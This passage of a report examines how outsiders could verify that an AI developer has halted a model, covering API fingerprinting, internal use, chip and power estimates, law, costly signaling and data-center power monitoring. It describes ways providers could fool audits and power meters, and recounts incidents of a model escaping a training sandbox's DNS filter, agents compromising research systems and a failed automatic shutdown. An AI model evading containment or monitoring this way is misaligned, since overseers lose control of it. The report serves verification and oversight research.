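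Smaller leaks are even harder to detect. If a service sent a random 1 percent of requests to a halted model, that model would answer only about two of 200 queries, well below the five to eight unusual answers that the *API-TAIL* test has to tolerate. Miao and colleagues can also estimate what share of answers comes from a second model, and in simulations with 2,500 queries their typical error was below 2 percentage points. That is accurate enough to detect a 10 percent leak, but a 1 percent leak could fall within the error.

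A verifier can also watch continuously for changes without identifying the model. Chauvin and colleagues look for very short prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to come first in the model's response. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to make the model start with the same one of those words every time. They found such prompts for 78 percent of 131 commercial services. They then monitored 53 services for 23 days, sending each of about five prompts three times a day, and found eight lasting changes. One was the switch that Together AI had announced. They estimate that even hourly monitoring would cost about 52 cents per service per year.

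Monitoring the service with outside queries could help date a rollback and show when something changed afterward. It can't distinguish the halted model's secret return from a software update. Ordinary users are a poor substitute for such monitoring. Chauvin and colleagues note that faults at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks, even though at their worst they degraded 16 percent of requests to one Claude model.

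### Slower, shorter and rationed answers

Throttling leaves the same model in place, so fingerprinting is little help. The verifier can instead measure an account's rate limit (how many requests it may send per minute), how long an answer takes to arrive, how many tokens arrive per second and how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

Waiting times vary widely even without throttling. Lin and colleagues repeatedly sent the same set of problems to GPT-4o on its official API, and the math answers took anywhere from under 3 seconds to about 2 minutes. They treat delays only as supporting evidence, because server load, network routing and a change of model can all cause them. Rate limits are also ambiguous. Chauvin and colleagues sometimes hit the limits of OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, when other customers' traffic was heavy.

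Slow answers can even mean that a service is doing more work, so they don't prove throttling. Chips usually process many customers' requests together, which slows each one but increases total output. Cai and colleagues measured this for a small Llama model on a single Nvidia H100 chip, while studying how a security feature affects performance. With the feature off, the chip produced 117 tokens per second for one request and 971 per second for 64 simultaneous requests, or about 15 for each. Each customer's speed would have fallen by 87 percent while the chip's total output rose more than eightfold.

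Repeated measurements can separate some of these causes. Congestion should ease at night and on holidays, so a limit that doesn't loosen at those times over several weeks is probably deliberate. But the verifier still learns only the limit on one account. If the company halves every customer's allowance and doubles the number of customers, total use can stay the same, and an outsider cannot measure that total.

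Shortened reasoning is easier to test for, at least on hard problems, though the effect may barely show on easy ones. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an operator can save chip time by cutting these short. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect at a reseller selling access to DeepSeek's reasoning model. Its score on a mathematics competition was 38.89 percentage points below the official service's, and its answers resembled those of DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. A verifier with scores from before the halt could run the same kind of test. But a software update or a new default setting could also lower scores, and some services hide the reasoning, so an outsider can't always measure its length directly.

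Limits on what a model may do are the most promising kind of throttling to check from outside. If a company promises that its model will no longer operate other software, a tester can ask the model to do so. If the model succeeds even once, the limit has failed for that account, but a refusal shows only that the limit worked on that occasion.

### Could the provider recognize the test?

All these methods assume that the provider treats the tester like any other customer. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could break that assumption by comparing incoming prompts with known test questions, sending the matches to the model it claims to be running, and sending everything else to another model. The audit by Miao and colleagues looks especially vulnerable to this, because they ask the same five odd questions 50 times each. They leave the problem of providers recognizing audit queries to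 future work.

Testers can make their questions look ordinary. Mei and colleagues drew theirs from real conversations, programming tasks and mathematics problems, and needed only one answer to each. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses harmless-looking questions that the tester can keep replacing, so a provider can't simply collect a list of them. The verifier can also spread 250 questions over 250 accounts. Or it can ask real customers for answers they have already received, which leaves the provider no test to recognize.

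Another way to catch a hidden model is to give the service difficult problems. If a service that supposedly runs an older model keeps solving problems that model always failed, a stronger model is probably answering. Wrong answers don't rule out a stronger model, because a provider can make a strong model give weak answers. Mei and colleagues cite research showing that providers can fake fingerprints, so a provider may also be able to disguise the style of the answers.

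These replies work best against the kind of fraud that most of the studies examine, in which a provider gives nearly everyone a cheap model and has to pick out the few people who are testing. A company that broke a halt would probably instead reserve the halted model for a short list of approved accounts. It wouldn't need to recognize the verifier's questions, because the verifier's accounts wouldn't be on the list.

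Recruiting real customers helps only if some of them still have access to the halted model. Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 business customers do, and the verifier persuades 500 customers, chosen at random, to share the answers they receive. The chance that at least one of the 500 has access is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. The real chance would be lower, since customers with secret access have the most reason to refuse. If only the company's own staff still use the model, recruiting customers will not detect that use.

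## Can a company withdraw an AI product and keep using it internally?

A company can easily close a model's API to customers and leave some copies running for its own staff. Anthropic's American employees, for example, could have kept using Fable 5 during its suspension, and outsiders had no way to tell whether they did.

Internal use is the largest gap in the evidence a verifier can gather from outside. The verifier has no API to query and no customers to recruit. Staff send their requests over the company's own network, and the resulting code and experiment results stay there too. The chips still give off heat, but they would also do that when running other work.

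Internal use may be what a rival fears most, because a developer's researchers use its models to help build the next ones. A company that stopped selling a model but kept it for research would lose revenue, but it could still pull ahead of a competitor that had shut its own model down completely.

### Models at work before their release

Developers often use strong models for weeks or months before the public can. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability and gave it only to selected organizations to help them secure their software. Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale on 9 June. So for about two months, nobody outside those organizations and Anthropic could have queried the model to check whether it was running.

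Outsiders learn of some internal models only because the developer mentions them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. The company first gave staff limited access to the model, then paused all internal access because it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. Outsiders had only OpenAI's account of both the internal use and the pause.

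Much of the internal work is AI research. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, researchers hand tasks to agents, which are models that do a job by operating other software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October agents working unaided completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Emberson estimated the growth rate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

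These figures probably overstate what a company would gain by secretly keeping one halted model. They count all use of agents, whichever model does the work, and a company that gave up its best model could fall back on the next best. People also still do much of the work. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also expected research as a whole to speed up less than the report's measures of agent use would suggest. Even so, a company that spends this much on agents has an obvious reason to want to use its strongest model again.

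Independent testers can't easily measure how large that advantage is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its latest evidence on the question in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) relied on public models, and a developer's unreleased models may be considerably stronger.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

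A recent case shows how little outsiders can confirm when a company halts internal work, even if the company is fairly open about it. On 20 September, OpenAI was training a research model on search tasks, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. The model found a gap in the DNS filtering and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further.

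The public heard about OpenAI's pause in training its latest models several days after the incident. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI decided to pause hours after a set of disclosures on Friday 25 September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI counts from the day it stopped the first run. But a rival government that had promised to match the pause day for day would have had to rely on OpenAI's own account of when it began and ended.

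The pause applied only to the most capable models, so researchers could keep using weaker ones. The most capable models could apparently still answer questions if they used no tools. Customers could probably keep using released products, since OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* treats the research settings as separate from the ones customers use.

An outsider who queried ChatGPT during those days would have been equally likely to get an answer with or without a pause. Satellite images and power meters probably wouldn't have revealed a pause either, judging by what had happened at OpenAI a month earlier. On 7 August the company restricted work on a model called Astra after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reported that over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the reinforcement learning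 workloads it analyzed. (In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and the training rewards success.) The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the loss.

Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in these workloads, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent, which is far too little to see in a thermal image. The data cover training experiments, but the same would probably happen after a halt in internal use, because researchers who lose one model have plenty of other work for the chips.

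A paused model may also keep running for permitted purposes. After agents compromised its research systems in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Astra-class experiments still used some chips between 20 July and 6 August, mostly to test new safety and security measures. Two rivals might want to allow such tests during a halt, since studying the feared model is one way to make it safe. The verifier would then have to distinguish safety tests from ordinary research on the same model, possibly done by the same people.

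A company can also be wrong about whether its own system has stopped. In August, Fortune reported that new OpenAI procedures required staff to pause a run if they could not dismiss an alert within 30 minutes. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in the September incident, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

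In *Control Room*, OpenAI has since described a system that connects every research inference workload, including model runs during training and evaluation, and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A verifier who could read the system's records, and trust that they were complete, would learn far more than from any satellite. But the records belong to OpenAI. Outside assessors from four organizations, including METR, started work inside the company only in November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, well after the pause had ended.

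There is no sign that OpenAI broke its pause, and its account is more believable because it includes embarrassing details such as the failed shutdown. That may be enough for a customer or a journalist, but a government deciding whether to switch off its own systems would want evidence that doesn't depend on the company's honesty.

### How few chips would it take?

Internal use can take far less computing than a popular public app, because it serves thousands of people rather than hundreds of millions. Suppose a company withdraws a model from sale but keeps it for 2,000 researchers, each running 20 agents at once. If each agent produces 50 tokens per second, the total is 2 million tokens per second. One chip serving many agents together can produce 2,000 tokens per second and draws 1.4 kW, including its share of cooling and other equipment. The company would therefore need 1,000 chips and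 1.4 MW of power.

1. The researchers run 2,000 × 20 = 40,000 agents.
2. The agents produce 40,000 × 50 = 2 million tokens per second.
3. Producing them takes 2,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 1,000 chips.
4. The chips draw 1,000 × 1.4 kW = 1.4 MW.

That is about 0.14 percent of the power of a 1,000 MW site. Network traffic would be just as hard to notice. At roughly four bytes of text per token, the 40,000 agents together would write about 8 megabytes per second, which a good home broadband connection can carry.

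Published figures can replace some of these assumptions, and the number of agents is the easiest to check. OpenAI says that in mid-August its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours to the day. If all the agents ran during working hours, each researcher had about three running at once. The median researcher's daily spending then rose roughly fourfold by October, from just over $600 to $2,400. If running time grew at the same rate, each researcher had about 12 agents running at once in October. With use doubling every month, that number would have reached 20 within weeks.

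The output of each chip is much less certain. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, an H100 produced 971 tokens per second with a small Llama model. A frontier model is far larger and so runs more slowly on the same chip, although newer chips and better software make up some of the difference. The power figure matters less. Epoch AI's numbers for the Abilene site imply about 1 kW, including cooling, for computing power equal to one H100, so 1.4 kW is if anything a little high. The figure of 2,000 researchers is still an assumption.

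A separate estimate, based on spending, is much higher. If 2,000 researchers each use $2,400 of AI a day, the total is $4.8 million. If we also assume that a chip rents for $3 an hour, or $72 a day, that would pay for about 67,000 chips. The real number is probably well below that, because list prices also have to cover profit and the cost of developing the model. But average spending is likely to be above the median, because a few researchers use far more than the rest.

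| What changes from the first calculation | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 1.4 MW |
| 3.1 agents per researcher (August) | 155 | 0.2 MW |
| 12.4 agents per researcher (October, estimated) | 620 | 0.9 MW |
| 971 tokens per second per chip | 2,060 | 2.9 MW |
| Based on spending, with a tenth of the list price going to chips | 6,700 | 9.3 MW |
| Based on spending, with the whole list price going to chips | 67,000 | 93 MW |

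The gap between the first and last rows is wide, partly because the first calculation counts only the text that agents write. Agents also use a lot of computing to read long files and their own earlier work. The true figure for a large developer is probably a few thousand chips or more.

A company could hide any of these amounts in a data center that is allowed to keep running other models. If the two sides had agreed to power down whole sites, 93 MW would stand out, but 1.4 MW could pass for lighting, security and pumps. A company could also keep the model for only its best 100 researchers, who by the first calculation would need 50 chips, drawing 70 kW. Most verification proposals would not cover anything that small. Even the 1,000-chip case may fall below the scale that Baker and colleagues set out to oversee.

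### What a verifier would need to know

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) discusses a closely related rule, under which a company must wait before using a new model internally. To check compliance, a verifier must first separate internal workloads from those of customers, then confirm that no internal workload runs the restricted model. The verifier must also account for all of the company's chips.

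Lifland adds that if the rule limits the use of AI for research, a company could have the research done through a model that is open to customers and bring the results back in, or it could use another company's model. A halt that banned AI research but allowed commercial sales would have the same loophole. A halt that covers every use of one model is simpler in this respect, since it doesn't matter who sent the request.

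Lifland proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their chips between uses, and that outside auditors check the reports. Employees are the other obvious source of evidence, because if a model helps 2,000 researchers, any of them could disclose that it is still in use.

### Which laws cover internal use?

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also summarize their assessments of those risks for the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

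These reports would help a verifier only a little. The law requires reporting on catastrophic risk, so a developer need not list the models its staff use or say when it has stopped using one. The state can keep the summaries confidential, and a foreign government has no right to see them. A halt as short as OpenAI's September pause could also begin and end between two quarterly reports. OpenAI has called for changes to SB 53 that would require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Those changes would improve companies' internal records but would not give a rival access to them.

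Most of the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, as well as models built and used solely for scientific research. Under one of its recitals, which guide interpretation, a model doesn't count as being on the market if the company uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A research model that never leaves the company can therefore fall largely outside the Act.

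The EU AI Act's exemption for research covers work done before a model reaches the market, and a withdrawn model has already been on the market. The Act doesn't clearly say whether the developer's duties end when sales do. If they continue, the developer of a model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk must keep assessing that risk and report serious incidents, but would not have to announce that internal use had stopped. The European Commission could ask, since it can demand information from such developers, but it would need a way to check the answer.

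Companies do some of this voluntarily. OpenAI has published a governance framework explaining how it meets the Californian law and the EU's code of practice. It says its broader safety framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A company can change a voluntary practice at any time, including during a halt.

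## Would a real halt show in the economy?

A developer that really halts its AI systems loses sales, its customers lose a tool they work with, and its researchers have to use weaker models. A verifier who can't see inside the company could try to infer a halt from these losses. Whether that works depends on what a developer would lose while faking a halt, a question that economists and political scientists study as costly signaling.

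### When a cost is informative

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can identify productive workers before hiring them. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting that much education would cost a less productive worker 1.5 and a more productive worker 0.75. Since it raises pay by 1, only the more productive workers get it. The employer can identify them by their education, even though it taught them nothing useful.

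Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would work the same way. But if education cost both groups the same, either everyone would study or nobody would, and the employer would learn nothing. An expensive act is therefore informative only if an insincere party would not find it worth imitating.

States have a similar problem when they try to convince each other of their intentions. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two solutions. A leader can sink costs by spending money up front, for example on mobilizing troops, or tie hands by making a commitment so public that voters would punish a retreat.

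The revenue lost in a halt builds up day by day. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) calls such losses installment costs and gives the example of maintaining a nuclear base abroad. A company that has just announced a halt has lost almost nothing, and it could restart before the losses grow. In Quek's experiments, installment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, so withdrawing a minor product for a week would probably persuade nobody.

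A public promise to halt is meant to bind whoever makes it, but the penalty for breaking it applies only if somebody finds out. If breaking the promise would cost a company $1 billion and the chance of discovery is 2 percent, the expected penalty is $20 million.

### Two halts that look the same

Suppose a company earns $100 million a day from selling a model and gets another $30 million a day of value from using it internally. If its rival believes the company has halted, the rival will halt too, which is worth $150 million a day to the company.

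| What the company does | Daily loss | Do customers lose the product? | Net daily gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends all use | $130 million | Yes | $20 million |
| Withdraws only the public product | $100 million | Yes | $50 million |
| Stops nothing | $0 | No | $0, because the rival doesn't halt |

When a company cuts off its customers' access to a model, they complain, switch and fall behind in the same way whether or not its own staff keep using it. A verifier might at first think it equally likely that the company stopped nothing, stopped all use, or cut off customers while secretly using the model internally. The customers' reactions could rule out the first possibility, but the other two would remain equally likely.

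Whatever the numbers, a company that cuts off its customers but keeps using its AI internally gives up less than one that halts completely. So whenever a full halt is worthwhile, a partial one is worth more. This is the reverse of Spence's condition, in which the insincere party has to give up more to send the same signal. Better economic data wouldn't distinguish the two companies, because both really do cause the disruption that the data would measure.

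### When a country depends on the system

The result can change if the rival's government or industry depends on the halted system. Suppose that hospitals, factories and ministries lose a further $70 million a day without it. Withdrawing the product would then cost the country $170 million a day, more than the $150 million it gains from the other side's halt, so a government that only wanted to trick its rival would not withdraw it.

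A government that fears the system has another reason to halt it. If it values the extra safety at $80 million a day, a full halt costs $200 million and brings benefits worth $230 million. Severe disruption would then be good evidence that the government is genuinely afraid.

The government may still allow internal use, depending on what it fears. If it mainly fears criminals misusing the model, withdrawing the product might provide $60 million of the safety benefit and ending internal use only $20 million. Since internal use is worth $30 million, the government would keep it. If it fears that the model itself will escape control, the two safety figures might be reversed, and it would end internal use as well.

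A verifier can estimate this dependence before a halt, when the rival has less reason to disguise it. Spence distinguishes signals, which people can alter, from indices such as age, which they can't. A country's dependence on an AI system is closer to an index, since no government can change it overnight. But a government that depends heavily on a model has a strong motive to exempt its own offices. If the ministries that used the model most kept working at their usual pace while private customers struggled, the verifier should suspect an exemption.

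### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT was an early test of how much disruption outsiders can measure. The country's data protection authority blocked the service on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban about four weeks later. Economists used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare programmers in Italy with those in neighboring countries.

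The best-known result is a 50 percent fall in output, which *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported within weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban. The paper used data on more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. The 50 percent figure refers only to the chance that a user published a new software release on a given day, and only among users who listed an employer or other organization. That chance averaged 2.4 percent and fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two business days after the ban. The effect had disappeared by the third business day, and broader measures of the same users' activity showed no significant change.

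People also looked for ways around the ban. Italian searches for VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to an anonymity network, rose by almost a tenth over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the time spent finding a way around the ban probably explained the short drop in output.

They later replaced that study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered over 36,000 users for four working days on either side of the ban. It found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of their output, although Italians closed fewer issues, the bug reports and requests attached to a project. Less experienced users became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban,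 perhaps because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) got a different result over a longer period. In *Beyond Code*, they followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 percent, measured by new projects, changes to code and proposed changes. They argue that a window of a few days misses effects that build up over a cycle of designing, writing and testing software. They also found that novices gained most from having ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that novices did better without it.

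A verifier should therefore not expect a clear answer from this kind of data. Two careful teams studied the same ban using data from the same website and disagreed about whether total output fell, even though they could compare changes in Italy with changes in France. A verifier might have no such comparison, because if a company withdraws a model worldwide, every country that used it is affected.

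Investors seem to have expected larger effects than either team measured on GitHub. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that shares in Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did about 9 percent worse during the ban than shares in less exposed firms. Share prices react quickly and are hard for a company to control, but they reflect what investors believe about a halt, and investors can't see internal use either.

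Most importantly for a verifier, all the disruption in Italy came from blocked access. OpenAI kept ChatGPT running throughout and served it to the rest of the world and to Italians with a VPN.

### Outages since then

AI tools have become far more capable since 2023, and people use them for much more of their work, so a halt would probably disrupt more now than it would have then. Most of the evidence comes from outages, which are usually too short to show how customers adapt.

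The most precise measurements come from stock markets, where researchers can compare trading minute by minute. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023 in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* The outages lasted about two hours on average, according to SMU, the team's university in Singapore. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6 percent, according to Lee in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*. Xiaoxue He, in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, found a similar fall of 5.6 percent in trading by private investors during outages in 2023 and 2024.

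The available data for 2025 and 2026 are mostly counts of user complaints. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes how the network-testing company Ookla analyzed 3.72 million problem reports from American users. Ookla counted a day as highly disrupted if a service received more than ten times its median number of reports. Four AI apps had six such days in total in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, including 39 for Claude. Some of the increase may only reflect a growing number of users, because Ookla used one median for the whole period. Even so, if severe faults are this common, a burst of complaints is poor evidence that a company has deliberately switched something off.

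Complaints about an outage also don't measure how much work was lost. After a Claude outage on 24 February 2026, a startup founder said that productivity in Silicon Valley had fallen by 90 percent, but nobody had measured it. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* includes the claim and a count of 4,700 error reports.

Anthropic's two-week suspension of Fable 5 was a much closer parallel to a halt. There seems to be no published estimate of its effect on customers' output. The effect may have been modest, because customers could switch to Anthropic's other models.

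A small experiment suggests how people cope when they have no substitute. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, to go without language models for four working days. Some postponed tasks until after the study or dropped them. Others accepted worse writing, asked colleagues for help or worked overtime. A verifier counting finished work would miss the overtime and the lower quality, and the postponed tasks would look like a dip followed by a recovery.

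### What hides a disruption

Customers who lose one AI service can often switch to another within minutes. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at about the same time. Complaints about Google's Gemini rose too, but 9to5Google's *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down* notes that Google never reported an outage. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) nevertheless lists Gemini among the failed services. People leaving the other services may have overloaded Gemini and caused the complaints. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* warns that users and software may redirect their traffic this way when a provider fails. A verifier relying on complaints could easily have concluded that Gemini was off when it may just have been unusually busy.

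Switching to other AI tools also shrinks the loss that a verifier is trying to measure. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, estimates that AI coding tools have together raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180 percent. The estimated gain is only 50 percent for the number of projects and 30 percent at the last stage the study measures. If removing the tools exactly reversed these gains, commits would fall by 64 percent and last-stage output by 23 percent. If nine in ten developers then switched to an equally good tool, commits would fall by only about 6 percent and last-stage output by about 2 percent. Bonabi and colleagues needed tens of thousands of users and two comparison countries to detect an effect of 6 percent.

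Some signs of a halt would show even if users switched to another AI tool, because they identify the tool used. In February 2026, METR (2026) put the share of GitHub commits written by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at about 4 percent. If Anthropic withdrew the agent, new commits labeled as its work should almost disappear from public projects, whatever its users chose instead. But that would confirm only the public withdrawal, not that Anthropic had stopped using the agent internally, because AI companies keep most of their own code private.

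Open-weight models hide the effects of a halt even better than rival services do, because a customer can download one and run it on local computers without adding to any provider's sales or traffic. The more a country's firms already use such models, the less a real halt of a closed model would disrupt them.

Finally, a government may control the economic figures. The measurements from Italy and the United States rely on data from private companies and exchanges, which neither government could easily edit. A state that controls its statistics could delay them until a halt was over, or hide a real slump to avoid looking weak. A verifier who sees no slump in such a country therefore can't conclude that the claimed halt is fake. Foreign firms with offices there could describe how their staff and suppliers were coping, but they too would know only that the public product was unavailable.

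## What can sensors and network taps inside a data center establish?

To find out whether a company still uses a withdrawn model internally, a verifier has to get closer to the chips. If the inspected party allows outside equipment into its data centers but won't reveal its weights, code or customers' messages, the verifier can fit sensors to the chips' power supply and taps to the network cables. Unlike security features built into the chips, this equipment belongs to the verifier.

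### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the energy a chip has used with the work its owner says it did.

1. A meter on the chip's power supply records the energy used over a period, such as an hour.
2. The verifier subtracts the overhead, which is the energy the chip uses even when idle, and divides the rest by the energy cost of one arithmetic operation. The result is an estimate of how many operations the chip performed.
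3. The verifier compares this estimate with the number of operations in the declared work.
4. If the chip seems to have done more than its owner declared, the verifier investigates the remainder, for example by asking for logs or inspecting the server.

The second step is the weak one because the energy used per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this energy on Nvidia's A100 chip. It ranged from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit arithmetic on unfavorable data. Even if the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, an operation could have used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The overhead could be between about 60 and 101 watts.

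A cheat can hide work inside these ranges. Suppose the owner of an A100 declares 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 40 percent of the chip's peak. An honest chip could draw up to 375 watts for that work, so the verifier has to accept any reading up to that level. The owner could do the same work with about 197 watts by choosing data that takes little energy to process and keeping the overhead low. The other 178 watts could power about 350 trillion hidden operations per second, at the lowest energy per operation the team measured for added work. That is more than the chip's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion, but the chip could manage it with 8-bit operations, which run twice as fast.

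Kimpson and colleagues put the worst case at 1.16 times the chip's declared-format capacity. That is an upper limit, because a single schedule may not be able to combine all the tricks. A cheating schedule they actually ran hid 0.41 of a chip's capacity while using no more energy than an honest run.

The ceiling falls to 0.34 if the verifier reruns the declared work to measure its true energy use and also knows the chip's clock speed. No method of learning the clock speed is ready to deploy, and without it the ceiling stays at about 1. The lowest figure, 0.059, also assumes that the hidden work resembles a real language model and that the chip's overhead is that of a working chip, not a cold one.

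The calculation is simpler for a chip that should be idle, because only the overhead is uncertain. The range of about 41 watts could hide operations at 26 percent of an A100's peak computing rate if they only multiplied zeros, which is useless work. At the energy per operation that Kimpson and colleagues measured for part of a real language model, it could hide about 5 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because the highest idle reading came just after heavy work and soon faded, and because generating text also uses a lot of energy to fetch data from memory.

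Compute accounting also assumes that the declared work ran. An owner could declare a job, skip it and use the energy to run the supposedly halted model, and the meter reading would look normal.

### Recognizing work by its current

The current a chip draws also varies in a pattern that depends on the work it is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether a verifier could use this pattern to catch undeclared work. He clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, trained a small language model or ran inference.

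In this test, the owner had declared idling and inference, and training was prohibited. A program learned what the declared work looked like from recordings of that work alone. It then scored how unusual each five-second window of new recordings was. An alarm began when three of five consecutive windows scored above a threshold set from separate recordings of declared work.

The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained prohibited training, although it had never been shown any. These included windows in which the training was disguised in one of five ways, such as running it alongside inference or making its timing irregular. In a continuous test, short bursts of training alternated with declared inference. The program caught all 188 bursts, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, although an alarm was already on when 47 of them began.

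The monitor raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was idle for almost all of that time and ran inference for less than half an hour, so the true false-alarm rate during inference could be as high as about six an hour.

The method depends on the reference, the recordings that define normal work. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the idle time, which a verifier would notice at once. But when he left idling out of the recordings the program learned from and kept it in those used to set the threshold, the threshold rose so far that the monitor raised no alarms and missed all 188 bursts.

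An owner could cause a similar failure on purpose by training while the verifier records the reference. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of threshold recordings hid the training run that most resembled inference. The corrupted monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training, so a verifier who tested it with ordinary training could miss the corruption. The verifier therefore has to control what the chip does while recording the reference. The recordings should also cover several days, because a reference made from about four minutes of one inference run flagged 29 percent of the same kind of inference on other days.

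An earlier approach trains a program on examples of permitted and prohibited work. Gargiulo and Kulp, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), recorded 17 models and 25 other kinds of work on an H200. According to Kimpson, their program recognized training with 97 percent accuracy on families of models it hadn't seen. Detection of one disguised form of light training fell to between 48 and 88 percent, but a second test raised it to at least 98 percent. Kimpson did not test that disguise or an opponent who adapts to the monitor.

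### Telling idle chips from busy ones

These experiments tested whether training could be detected when inference was allowed. To verify a halt in use, the verifier must instead detect inference with the halted model.

If the owner has agreed to leave the chips idle, the verifier needs a monitor that treats idling as normal and inference as suspicious. Kimpson did not test a monitor trained only on idling. In the closest test, a monitor trained only on the answer-writing stage of inference flagged every idle window, so the two patterns clearly differ. A monitor trained on idling would probably flag inference too, but it could be less reliable because idling varied from day to day and the recording equipment had no filter against high-frequency noise, which may have dominated the idle signal.

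Kimpson's program also did not use the size of the current, which is the most obvious difference. In *AI Load Dynamics* (2025), the current drawn by a consumer graphics card running a small Llama model jumped from 5–10 amperes to 25–30 during bursts of inference and fell back within tens of milliseconds. A verifier should easily notice sustained inference on a chip that is supposed to be idle.

A model can also sit in a chip's memory, ready to answer, without leaving a useful trace in the chip's power use. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, compared chips holding a real model with chips holding the same amount of empty data. Their power use differed by less than half a watt on all three types of chip tested. A power sensor can therefore help show that a model isn't answering, but not that the owner has unloaded it.

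In a selective halt the chips keep running permitted models, so the verifier has to tell one model's inference from another's. Neither team tested this. It may be impossible from electrical current alone when the halted model and its replacement have the same structure, because they perform the same operations in the same order with different numbers. In support of this, Kimpson's monitor flagged training just as reliably when the chip discarded every change to the weights, which suggests that the pattern depends on the operations rather than their results.

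### Network taps

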